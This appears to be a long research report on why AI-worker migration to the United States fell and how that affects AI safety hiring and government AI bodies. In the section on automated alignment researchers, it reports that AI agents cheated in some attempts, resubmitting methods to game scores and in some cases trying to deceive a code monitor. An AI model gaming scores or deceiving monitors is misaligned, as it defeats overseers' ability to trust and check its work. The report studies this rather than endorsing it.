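Technology companies hired quickly during the pandemic and then cut jobs. The tracker Layoffs.fyi counted about 165,000 job cuts at technology companies worldwide in 2022, 264,000 in 2023 and 150,000 in 2024. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each cut at least 10,000 jobs between late 2022 and spring 2023. American software job advertisements on Indeed reached more than double their pre-pandemic level in 2022, but in early 2025 they were about a third below it.

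A hiring slump fits the timing of the fall in net flow, which peaked in 2022. It also fits Revelio Labs' finding that technology workers had been moving less in both directions across the Atlantic since 2023. American visa rules or grant cuts might stop a German engineer from going to California, but they would give an American no reason to turn down a job in Berlin. A hiring slump on both sides would reduce moves in both directions. Science|Business (2026) also names layoffs as a possible cause of the change in transatlantic moves, alongside the political climate.

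A modest fall in arrivals would also be enough to produce the AI Index figures. If 2% of AI workers leave the United States each year, arrivals would have had to fall by 28%, from about 8,300 in 2022 to 6,000 in 2024, which is much less than the fall in software job advertisements.

The main objection is that demand for AI specialists fell far less than demand for programmers. According to Stanford HAI's reports, AI jobs fell from 2.0% of all American job advertisements in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, then recovered to about 1.8% by 2024. So demand fell by at least a fifth relative to the whole job market, but only briefly. Visa applications can take a year, which might explain why fewer people arrived even after hiring improved.

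New doctoral graduates seem to have had little trouble finding jobs. The departments that the Computing Research Association tracks awarded about 900 computer science doctorates in 2020 and 1,351 in 2025. Over the same period, the share of doctoral graduates with known jobs who went into industry rose from 60.4% to 61.4%. If those shares apply to all these graduates, companies hired about 540 of them in 2020 and 830 in 2025. An increase of about half would be unlikely if demand for people with doctorates had collapsed.

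The H-1B lottery also makes it harder to explain the fall by weaker job demand. In every year of the slump, employers registered several times as many people as there were places, so weaker demand reduced the number of registrations but left no places empty. It could have reduced H-1B arrivals of AI workers only if demand fell faster among AI employers than among others, and the job advertisements suggest the opposite. The slump must therefore have affected migration mainly through visas without a cap, such as the L-1 for company transfers, or by causing more people to leave.

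More researchers may plausibly have left the country, since a worker on an H-1B who loses a job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The annual net gain fell by about 2,300 people between 2022 and 2024, or about 1% of the AI authors and inventors in the United States. A rise from 2% to 3% in the share leaving each year would account for the whole fall, even if arrivals had not changed. Nobody has measured departures well enough to say whether this happened.

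The job market explains the further 80% fall in net flow in 2025 much less well. AI companies were competing fiercely for staff that year, and Meta was offering some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Some AI workers lost their jobs, including about 600 at Meta, but experienced people from a leading laboratory could usually find new ones quickly. Visa policy and reporting lag explain the 2025 fall better.

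### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, nearly matched the best American models of the time. Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a Hoover Institution study done in collaboration with Stanford HAI. They took each person's past institutions from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Johnston and Zegart (2026) extended the study in an update for the Hoover Institution.

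| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese institutions only | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| An American institution at any time | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 researchers in the first study who had been to the United States, 31 had an American affiliation for only one year, and nine for five years or more. Only 15 still had one in 2025. In the update, 70.3% of authors who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has trouble keeping the researchers it trains, and that China can now produce leading AI researchers without American help.

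The evidence for the first conclusion is weak because the sample includes only people who wrote papers for DeepSeek. Anyone who left China for California and stayed there is very unlikely to have done so, which means the sample probably overstates how many Chinese researchers return. Sheehan and Zhuang, who began with leading Chinese researchers already in the United States, found that most had stayed.

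Some of the career histories also look wrong. Zegart and Johnston list Wenfeng Liang among the authors who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but published biographies of DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, place his education and career entirely in China. The American employers listed for other authors include a children's hospital and a pharmaceutical company. OpenAlex has probably merged records of different people with the same name. Such errors would add American affiliations that DeepSeek's staff never had, so the true share with careers only in China is probably higher than the study found.

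Not all of the authors are researchers, either. The paper for DeepSeek's V3 model lists 197 authors, including 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance. These people might well have spent their whole careers in China even if all the company's scientists had trained abroad.

The second conclusion therefore has better support than the first, and it agrees with the Carnegie Endowment's finding that more researchers with undergraduate degrees from China now work in China. But it can't explain the 89% fall, because the AI Index series hardly covers moves to or from China.

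### Jobs and pay in China

Chinese researchers now have more reason to stay in China. The rapid growth in NeurIPS authors working there suggests that the country has many more research jobs than before. These jobs can pay well. In early 2025 DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, advertised research posts at up to about 1.5 million yuan a year, or roughly $210,000. Leading American companies pay senior researchers several times as much, but Chinese researchers don't have to enter a visa lottery to work at home.

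China has had much less success recruiting foreign researchers. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Yet Carnegie found about 30 times as many Chinese-origin researchers in the United States as American-origin researchers in China. China competes with the United States mainly for Chinese researchers, and hardly at all for the Indians, Canadians and Europeans who make up much of the AI Index series.

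### What other countries have recruited

Many governments have set up schemes to attract scientists from the United States since early 2025. Their budgets are easier to find than the number of people who have moved:

| Scheme | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, Choose Europe | €500 million for 2025–27 | No overall target |
| Aix-Marseille University, France | €15 million | About 20 posts planned, nearly 300 applicants |
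| Austrian Academy of Sciences | About €500,000 for each fellow | 25 recruited |
| Britain, Global Talent Fund | £54 million over five years | 60 to 80 researchers planned |
| Canada, talent programme of December 2025 | C$1.7 billion over more than a decade | More than 1,000 planned |

These schemes cover every field of science, and some favour climate research or medicine. Canada's is the largest, but even if it recruited all 1,000 people from the United States, that would average fewer than 100 a year. If one in ten worked on AI, the United States would lose fewer than ten AI researchers a year to Canada's scheme.

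An October 2026 Associated Press report carried by Fortune says the total number of scientists who have left cannot be quantified. It also says that Canada, France, Belgium and Finland are publicising their recruits, and that more than half of American states have lost scientists to foreign schemes, a count that could include states that lost only one person. The named examples come from many fields. Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad* describes a particle physicist who moved to France, and the Fortune article describes a marine scientist who moved to Finland.

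The Gulf states compete more directly for AI staff. The United Arab Emirates has a university devoted to AI and offers ten-year residence to skilled workers, and Saudi Arabia is investing heavily in data centres and research. Neither country publishes a count of AI researchers recruited from the United States. According to LinkedIn, the Emirates had a net gain of about 4 AI workers per 10,000 members in 2024, roughly four times the American rate. But its workforce is much smaller, and many of the newcomers probably came from India or Europe.

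People who might otherwise have moved to the United States seem to have stayed where they were more often than they chose a different destination. Rival countries' net flows should have grown if they had taken these people, but in the AI Index series Britain's net gain in 2025 was small, and Canada had a net loss. BCG also found less AI migration worldwide that year.

Foreign applications for computing doctorates nearly doubled before 2025, which suggests that interest in the United States was also growing, at least among future researchers. Better jobs at home may still have kept some people from moving, particularly in India, whose net outflow shrank while the American inflow fell. This is the most plausible form of the competition argument, but the evidence for it comes largely from Zeki's own data.

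### Ranking the three causes

Job demand has the strongest evidence as an explanation of the fall since 2022, followed by research funding and then competition from other countries. The evidence for job demand is still circumstantial. The drop in demand came at the right time and was plausibly large enough, but nobody has linked the layoffs to the departures of particular AI workers. Research funding has a better documented mechanism, in which delayed grants lead to smaller doctoral intakes, and it would rank first as an explanation of the doctoral places lost since 2025. Other countries' recruitment schemes are too new and small to have had much effect, though better jobs in India could move competition up the ranking.

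Four sets of data would test this order:

- **Arrivals and departures by type of employer.** Zeki could publish these from its existing career histories. If funding mattered most, the fall would be concentrated in universities. If job demand did, it would be concentrated in companies and begin in late 2022.
- **AI job advertisements by year.** CSET has already classified American advertisements back to 2010 by whether the job involves building AI. Yearly totals would show how far demand for such people fell after 2022, and when it recovered.
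- **Doctoral offers and acceptances by nationality.** Fewer offers to Americans and foreigners alike would point to funding. If universities made as many offers as before but fewer foreigners enrolled, visas or competition from abroad would be more likely.
- **The location of new AI doctoral graduates.** A survey like the one in physics, with a question about why people left, could separate those who lost funding from those who had a better offer abroad.

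## What a smaller inflow does to safety research

American safety research probably loses fewer than ten hires a year because of the smaller inflow, most of them experienced people. Junior applicants far outnumber the places open to them, so an employer can usually replace one who can't get a visa, but experienced researchers are much harder to replace. Nobody has counted the hires lost to immigration problems, so this estimate is based on the size of the field, the people training for it and the skills its employers say they lack.

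### The lost-hire estimate

The lost-hire estimate multiplies four values:

lost hires = hires needed × share who would have to immigrate × share of those blocked × share of blocked hires not replaced or employed abroad

Suppose that safety employers in the United States need 100 hires in a year, that 40% of them would have to immigrate, and that visa rules and other obstacles block 25% of those 40 people, or ten. Employers fill some of the ten posts with people already in the country and give some of the blocked candidates jobs abroad. If neither solution works for 40% of the ten posts, the field loses four hires.

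An obstacle that stops a quarter of immigrants therefore reduces total hiring by only 4% in this invented case. The estimate doesn't count a researcher who takes a job in London instead of Berkeley as a loss, because she still works in safety research, even though the United States loses her.

### The size and location of the field

About 620 people worked full-time on safety research in September 2025, according to the most detailed public count, which lists about 70 organisations. The total had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would reach about 750 by September 2026. The larger groups include the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30.

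The true number is probably higher. The count omits many university researchers whose groups aren't labelled as safety groups, and its figures for each organisation are rough estimates. For example, it lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a staff member put the number at about 18. The count also includes one organisation twice, which slightly inflates the total.

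About 350 people on the list work for organisations with headquarters in the United States, and about 140 for organisations with headquarters in Britain. Most of the others work in Canada, China or continental Europe, or for groups whose staff are spread over several countries. London is the second centre. Besides the Security Institute and Google DeepMind, it has Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and ARENA, a short course in the engineering skills that safety research requires.

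These figures allow a rough estimate of yearly hiring needs. An American field of 350 people that grows by 21% a year adds about 75 people. If one in ten also leaves each year, employers need to replace another 35, which brings the total to about 110 hires. If the count misses nearly half of the field, as it did at the Berkeley centre, the total is closer to 200.

### The people in the training programmes

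The best information on nationality comes from MATS. It says that roughly half of its fellows are international and that it had trained 446 people by early 2026, so about 220 of them came from outside the United States. MATS now reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, down from about 80% at the start of the year. If the rate is the same for the international fellows, about 165 of them work in the field. That would be more than a fifth of everyone in it, even if the field has grown to 750 people.

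These numbers show how much the field relies on people from many countries, but not how many of them needed to move to the United States. Some already lived there as students, and others now work in London or in their home countries. The reported share still working in the field may also be too high, because the MATS alumni survey is voluntary and mostly successful alumni respond, according to an internal analysis by MATS (2026).

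Other programmes publish less information. Constellation's Astra Fellowship, also in Berkeley, offers visa support and reports that over 80% of its first cohort moved to full-time safety jobs. The Anthropic Fellows Program has in the past required applicants to already have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, which ruled out most of the people a visa restriction would affect.

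The MATS research fellowship received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field. By the review's estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete such fellowships in 2026, about three times the number who work in safety research. Some people will complete two fellowships and be counted twice, but there are still many more trainees than jobs.

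The total number of applications to MATS has risen despite tighter American visa rules. MATS received 2,210 completed applications for its summer 2026 cohort, up from 1,296 for the previous one, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Applications for the summer cohort closed in January 2026, four months after President Trump ordered the $100,000 H-1B fee. The figures aren't broken down by nationality, so foreign applications could have fallen while American ones rose.

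The drop in the share of applicants with doctorates in the same data, from 28% to 8%, is almost certainly an error. The four education levels add up to about 100% in earlier cohorts but only 75% in the latest one, so a quarter of the applicants are missing from the breakdown.

The MATS waiting list shows how easily a programme could replace fellows who can't get visas. Mentors ranked 189 applicants as good enough to take, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on the waiting list. If half of those with offers were international and a quarter of that half couldn't get a visa, MATS would have to fill about 16 places, with about four candidates on the waiting list for each.

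The replacements would probably be almost as good, as far as anyone can tell in advance. In three earlier cohorts, the information in people's applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test helped people get in but had no relation to their ratings afterwards. A programme that selects this imprecisely loses little, on average, by taking the next person on its list, though it could lose someone exceptional without knowing it.

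### What limits hiring

At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly about technical work. They described many talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to train them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few people before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff.

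80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) adds that research managers, who keep other people's projects on course, are hard to find. The job requires some knowledge of safety research, management experience and good interpersonal skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that senior staff and heads of operations are also hard to find.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because 80,000 Hours based its account on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* acknowledges relying heavily on Kidd and MATS too. MATS is a training programme, so it also has a reason to describe its field as short of talent. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* gives the finding some separate support. It reports that the main difficulty is finding people who can own and lead work independently. BlueDot also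 trains people for the field, but it spoke to the employers itself.

Job advertisements are better evidence, because they show what employers do. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected all 69 posts that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6% (about four posts) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Most of the rest had titles that didn't indicate seniority. Organisations often fill senior posts through personal contacts without advertising them, so the real share of senior posts could be higher.

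The strongest evidence on the other side is a survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, reported in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025). Barnes concludes that people often don't need ten years of experience or rare skills to contribute. For policy jobs, one to three years could be enough. His advice applies only partly to technical research posts, because leaders said a short course or fellowship would not be enough preparation for them.

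Both views can be right, because applicants are plentiful for junior posts and scarce for senior ones. An increase in junior applicants makes the shortage of supervisors worse at first and takes several years to relieve it. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, each with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so a mentor who took part in all three would train three or four people a year. Losing one such mentor to a visa problem could leave several juniors, including Americans, without a place.

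Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than grantmakers' time. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and miss some promising projects because they are too busy. The paper also predicted that Anthropic's stock market flotation would bring in much more money, which could make demand for staff grow faster than 21% a year. Some larger organisations told MATS that they could have absorbed more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

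Neither the MATS interviews nor Barnes's survey lists visas among the main obstacles, which suggests that immigration is a secondary problem for most employers. But employers were describing the kinds of people they lacked, not why they failed to hire particular candidates, and an organisation that never considers applicants from abroad won't notice a visa problem. One answer in Barnes's survey did concern nationality, but it came from Europe, where employers had trouble finding European citizens who knew the field.

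### Refusals, relocations and remote posts

Safety employers and training programmes publish plans for visa problems, but not how many people have had them. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, an advertisement for the programme, offers London as a fallback for anyone who can't get an American visa. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the programme provides J-1 exchange visas for Berkeley but no visa support for London. The fallback therefore works best for people who can already work in Britain. An Indian fellow refused an American visa would have to arrange her own British one within a few weeks. Fellows can also take part remotely if their mentor agrees.

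Official filings show that some safety nonprofits sponsor few H-1B workers. Ellis' *FAR AI, Inc* compiles the wage declarations that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has filed for such workers. It lists eight declarations in 2023, five in 2024, two in 2025 and two so far in 2026. Ellis' *Center for AI Safety* lists three in 2023 and two in 2025 for the nonprofit of that name.

FAR.AI's visa filings began to fall before the restrictions of 2025, so the decline isn't evidence that the restrictions stopped anyone. A declaration can also be for someone who is renewing a visa or changing jobs. In its job advertisement *Research Engineer*, FAR.AI offers to sponsor visas for people who work in Berkeley and to hire others remotely in most countries, through a local company that formally employs them. The fall in filings could therefore mean that FAR.AI hired fewer foreigners or that more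 of them stayed in their home countries.

### One candidate's choices

Meera is an invented but realistic candidate whom METR wants to hire. She is 28, lives in Bangalore and has worked as a software engineer for five years. She has written two conference papers on testing language models, and she spent a summer in Berkeley as a MATS fellow on a J-1 visa.

An H-1B at an exempt nonprofit is the easiest route to Berkeley. METR (2026) tells applicants for an infrastructure post that it can likely sponsor an H-1B outside the yearly cap, so Meera would not have to enter the lottery. Immi-USA's *H-1B Cap Exempt Employers, Processing Times, Eligibility, Transfers* explains that exempt employers can apply at any time of year and for any number of people.

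The main risk is that the government wins its appeal, in which case the $100,000 fee would apply again because Meera lives abroad. METR's *Senior Software Engineer* listing gives a salary of $240,558 to $318,138 in Berkeley, so the fee would equal about 40% of her first year's pay at the lower end. METR might well pay that for an experienced engineer, but a smaller organisation might not. The visa would also tie her to exempt employers, so she would have to go through the lottery if she later wanted to join Anthropic on an H-1B.

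To qualify for an O-1A, Meera needs to meet three of the eight criteria. Her papers could count as one and the salary METR is offering as another. If she reviewed papers for a conference, she might meet a third. The visa lasts three years at first and has no limit on renewals, according to Illinois Tech's *O-1A the Best U.S. Work Visa* (2026). An O-1A would also make it easier to move to a company later. But an officer could decide that two papers and a good salary are not extraordinary, so it makes sense for her to start on the H-1B and apply for an O-1A once her record is stronger.

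Apollo Research or Google DeepMind could sponsor her for a post in London on a British skilled worker visa, which has no lottery or yearly cap. She would leave METR but stay in safety research, close to many others in the field, and could still work with people in Berkeley.

FAR.AI could employ Meera remotely from Bangalore without a visa. Her rent would be lower and she could stay near her family. The drawback is that she would be harder to supervise, and supervision is already scarce. MATS urges its fellows to attend in person because they learn so much from daily contact with others. Remote work would suit Meera better than it would suit a new graduate, since she already knows how to run a project.

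Meera therefore has four ways to stay in the field, two of which take her to the United States. Someone without an employer has fewer. In *Can independent researchers get a sponsored visa for the US*, a grant-funded researcher in Canada asked an online forum whether any organisation would sponsor independent researchers. The only suggestion was to approach a university, and the researcher was happy to stay in Canada and work remotely. The travel ban would leave an Iranian with Meera's record almost no chance of reaching Berkeley, so he or she would have to choose between London and remote work.

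### The estimate with better values

The evidence gives a plausible range for each of the four values, though only the first two come from data on safety research:

- **Hires needed:** 110 to 200 a year, from the head count.
- **Share who would have to immigrate:** 30% to 50%. The upper figure is the international share of MATS fellows. The lower one is a guess that allows for foreigners who already live in the United States.
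- **Share blocked:** an eighth to a half, the range for the fall in arrivals of all AI workers in 2025. This is probably too high for safety research, because some of those people stayed away for lack of a job, and because many safety employers are exempt from the H-1B cap.
- **Share not replaced or employed abroad:** 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured this. The lower figure would suit a fellowship with a waiting list, and the upper one a post that only a few people in the world could fill.

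The table changes one value at a time from a baseline of 110 hires, 40%, 25% and 40%, which multiply to give 4.4 lost hires.

| Value changed | Range | Lost hires at the low end | Lost hires at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires needed | 110 to 200 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| Share who would have to immigrate | 30% to 50% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Share blocked | 12.5% to 50% | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Share not replaced or employed abroad | 10% to 80% | 1.1 | 8.8 |

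Doubling any of the values doubles the result, so the least certain value matters most. That is the last one, the share of blocked immigrants who don't find work elsewhere, which could change the estimate eightfold. The share blocked could change it fourfold. With all four values at their highest, the loss would be 40 people a year, but that would require half of all immigrants to be blocked and hardly any of them to find work in London or at home.

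Separate estimates for junior and senior staff are more realistic. Suppose half of the 110 hires are junior, 50% of those would have to immigrate, 25% of that group are blocked, and the field loses 10% of the people blocked. It then loses about 0.7 junior hires a year. Senior people are more likely to live in the United States already and to qualify for an O-1A, so suppose 30% would have to immigrate and 12.5% of those are blocked. If the field loses 80% of the people blocked, it loses about 1.7 senior hires a year. The total loss is between two and three people a year, about 70% of them senior.

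A yearly estimate leaves out the slower effect on the supply of supervisors. Many of the people who could be supervisors in 2032 are starting doctorates or fellowships now, and American computer science departments admitted 15% fewer doctoral students in 2025. Replacing a blocked junior researcher with someone from a waiting list prevents this loss only if the replacement stays in the field as long and becomes as capable.

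### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents can now do some of the work that junior safety researchers do, which makes a blocked junior hire easier to replace. The most direct evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

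For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Other agents surveyed the existing research, and the five read the survey.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.
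5. All five agents could see the scores and build on one another's methods.

The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours to devise a method. On the seven problems the researchers submitted ideas for, the best agent method beat the best human one after about six hours on average.

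The comparison favours the agents because the researchers had one attempt each and never saw a score, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. For three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the model's behaviour and preserved its other abilities, so the agents only had to score above zero. A fairer test would let researchers revise their methods for two days with the same feedback the agents had.

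The agents' clearest advantage is cost. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. A full run of five agents for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than paying one researcher for eight hours. These figures leave out the computing power for training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier project that cost $22 an hour with that computing power included. The project spent $18,000 on 800 hours of work and closed 97% of the performance gap between a model trained on imperfect labels and one trained on correct answers.

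One result casts doubt on the need for senior researchers too. Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did equally well. But people had already done much of the hard thinking by deciding which ten problems mattered and building tests to measure them. The agents would have nothing to aim at if a problem was new or nobody knew how to measure it.

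The agents also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to deceive the monitor. None of the winning methods involved cheating. Agents that tried harder to hide their cheating would be more difficult to catch.

Claude Sonnet 5 trained a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, for about 60 hours and brought its score on an automated behaviour test to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet had used the same test to improve its methods, so the 65% score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

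AI models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model, discuss their disagreements and score the proposals again. Baig et al. then asked AI models to pick the better proposal in 92 pairs, selected because one proposal had clearly scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. Almost all the models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did very well on general tests of AI agents.

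With so few pairs, each score could be wrong by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. The researchers also agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see whether the preferred ones lead to better research, so even agreement wouldn't show that a judgment was right.

Together, these studies suggest that AI agents reduce the loss from a blocked junior more than the loss from a blocked senior. Similarly, the people MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They said that experienced engineers notice when an AI tool writes bad code, while juniors often accept it. But if employers stop hiring juniors for routine technical work, fewer people, foreign or American, will gain the experience they need to become good supervisors.

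## What a smaller inflow does to government AI bodies

American government AI bodies have so far lost almost no staff to the fall in arrivals, because they employ almost only citizens. They have lost far more to budget limits, dismissals and political disputes. The fall will affect federal hiring mainly from the late 2030s, when people who would have come in 2025 could have started to become citizens.

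### Who may hold a federal job

Most federal employees belong to the competitive service, which hires through open competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*. Executive Order 11935, from 1976, restricts these jobs to citizens and "nationals", a small group made up mainly of people born in American Samoa. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) explains in *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply?* that agencies can in rare cases hire a noncitizen when no qualified citizen is available. The Department of Commerce (2023) notes that OPM can also approve temporary appointments.

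The 1976 order doesn't apply to the excepted service, which covers jobs that agencies fill outside the usual competition, such as lawyers' posts. But according to the federal job site USAJOBS, immigration law must still allow the person to work, and Congress's yearly spending acts forbid agencies to pay many noncitizens. Green card holders who are seeking citizenship are exempt from the spending ban, so they can take some excepted jobs. Someone on a student visa or an H-1B generally can't.

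The main American body for testing advanced AI hires only US citizens. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by the end of September 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory agency in the Department of Commerce. Employment there "requires U.S. citizenship", according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

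Noncitizens can still work alongside CAISSI's staff if someone else employs them. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISSI*, a December 2025 call for experts, listed options including guest research and collaboration with nonprofits, as well as federal jobs.

| Route | Employer | Open to noncitizens? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff post at CAISSI | Federal government | No |
| Research associate at NIST | Partner university | Yes, though NIST prefers citizens |
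| Guest researcher | Home institution | Sometimes, subject to security checks |
| Temporary assignment from a university or state government | Home institution | Depends on the agency |
| Contractor | Private firm | Depends on the contract and any clearance |
| Loan from another federal agency | That agency | Rarely, since the agency's own staff are nearly all citizens |

NIST relies heavily on these routes. In January 2025 it had 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. SURA's *NIST PREP AI Computer Scientist* advertised one AI post in the university programme at $80,000 to $150,000. However, one CAISI team takes postdoctoral researchers through a National Academies programme that, at NIST, accepts only US citizens.

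### How fewer arrivals reach government

Naturalisation is the slowest route, usually taking a foreign doctoral student well over a decade. Someone the United States failed to attract in 2025 could hardly have joined CAISI before about 2037. Most naturalised citizens who apply today arrived before 2015. Net flow in the AI Index series peaked in 2022, and many people who arrived around then will become eligible for citizenship in the 2030s, so the supply of naturalised AI workers will probably grow for some years before it shrinks.

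The government can lose outside advisers much sooner. A foreign postdoctoral researcher who can't get a visa can't be a guest researcher at NIST this year, and a foreign professor who takes a job in Toronto instead of Pittsburgh is less likely to advise an American agency. Video calls can replace some of this contact, but not work on sensitive systems that must be done on site.

Companies that can't bring in a foreign engineer may also offer more money to an American one, whom a government body might otherwise have hired. The effect of one year's drop should be small. If about 60% of the AI authors and inventors in the United States are originally from there, as in Zeki's previous edition, they number about 132,000. Companies would need less than 1% of them to make up for the drop of about 1,250 people in 2025. Ten years of similar drops would matter more, especially for the few specialists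 who can test advanced models.

### The hiring drive of 2023 and 2024, and the cuts that followed

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 started a government-wide drive to recruit AI specialists. By October 2024 the White House reported 250 hires, and the task force in charge planned more than 500 others by September 2025 (Frazier, 2025, *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*). Net migration of AI workers was already falling, but the drive recruited mainly citizens because the jobs were ordinary federal ones. Hiring could rise while migration fell because the government was short of money and attractive posts, not of Americans with AI skills.

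In February 2025 the Trump administration prepared to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, whom agencies can dismiss more easily than established staff, so such cuts fall hardest on units that have just been hiring. The dismissals were still only planned when Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted", and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported the same day that officials had not settled their scope.

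Frazier compares the loss of "500 AI experts" with the 205 people who earned AI doctorates in 2022. The comparison is misleading because the 497 people behind the "500" figure worked across NIST, including on its semiconductor programme, and only some of them can have been AI experts.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that posts in the laboratory programmes fell by 8%, from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. In the part of the budget that covers AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, they fell by only 3%, from 385 to 373. But the laboratory programmes had the equivalent of 2,218 full-time staff in 2025, which suggests that many of their posts were empty or filled for only part of the year.

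The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a separate body that protects power grids, water systems and other essential services, lost more people. Nearly 1,000 of its employees, almost a third, have resigned or lost their jobs since President Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). CISA's acting director planned to hire 300 people.

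The administration has since resumed recruiting technologists. In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 people for terms of up to two years. GovExec (2026) reports that companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir can lend it employees and keep their jobs open. A full first group would be four times the 250 hires the Biden White House reported, but it would include software engineers and data specialists who don't work on AI. An engineer at Meta on an H-1B could not simply join, because the visa ties her to Meta and the spending ban would normally stop an agency from paying her.

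### Money and posts at CAISSI

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to IFP. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200, benefits and other costs. It then adds 10% for overhead, and 18% of that total for contracts and computing power, which brings the cost to about $454,000 per person. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 33 people.

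NIST's own plans imply a similar cost. It has asked Congress for $16.05 million to add 34 AI posts in 2027, or $472,000 each. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) says the money would raise CAISSI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, including an adjustment for inflation. If the estimate that CAISSI now has 33 people is about right, it would roughly double in size. NIST's 93 existing AI posts don't show how large CAISSI is, because they include AI work in the rest of the agency.

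IFP thinks CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration asks of it in the AI Action Plan. At the same cost per head, that would pay for about 185 people. IFP campaigns for more spending of this kind, though it kept some of its staffing estimates low because other agencies and outside researchers could share the work. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors legislation on CAISI, puts the need at close to $100 million, according to FedScoop. The shortage of posts is therefore probably real, even if 185 is too many.

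CAISI was still recruiting in December 2025. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a research scientist position paying $120,579 to $195,200 a year. METR's lowest advertised salary for a senior software engineer is 23% above the top of that range, and AI companies can pay several times as much. IFP notes that special rules let NIST pay senior scientists more than the usual ceiling, but doing so uses up its small budget faster.

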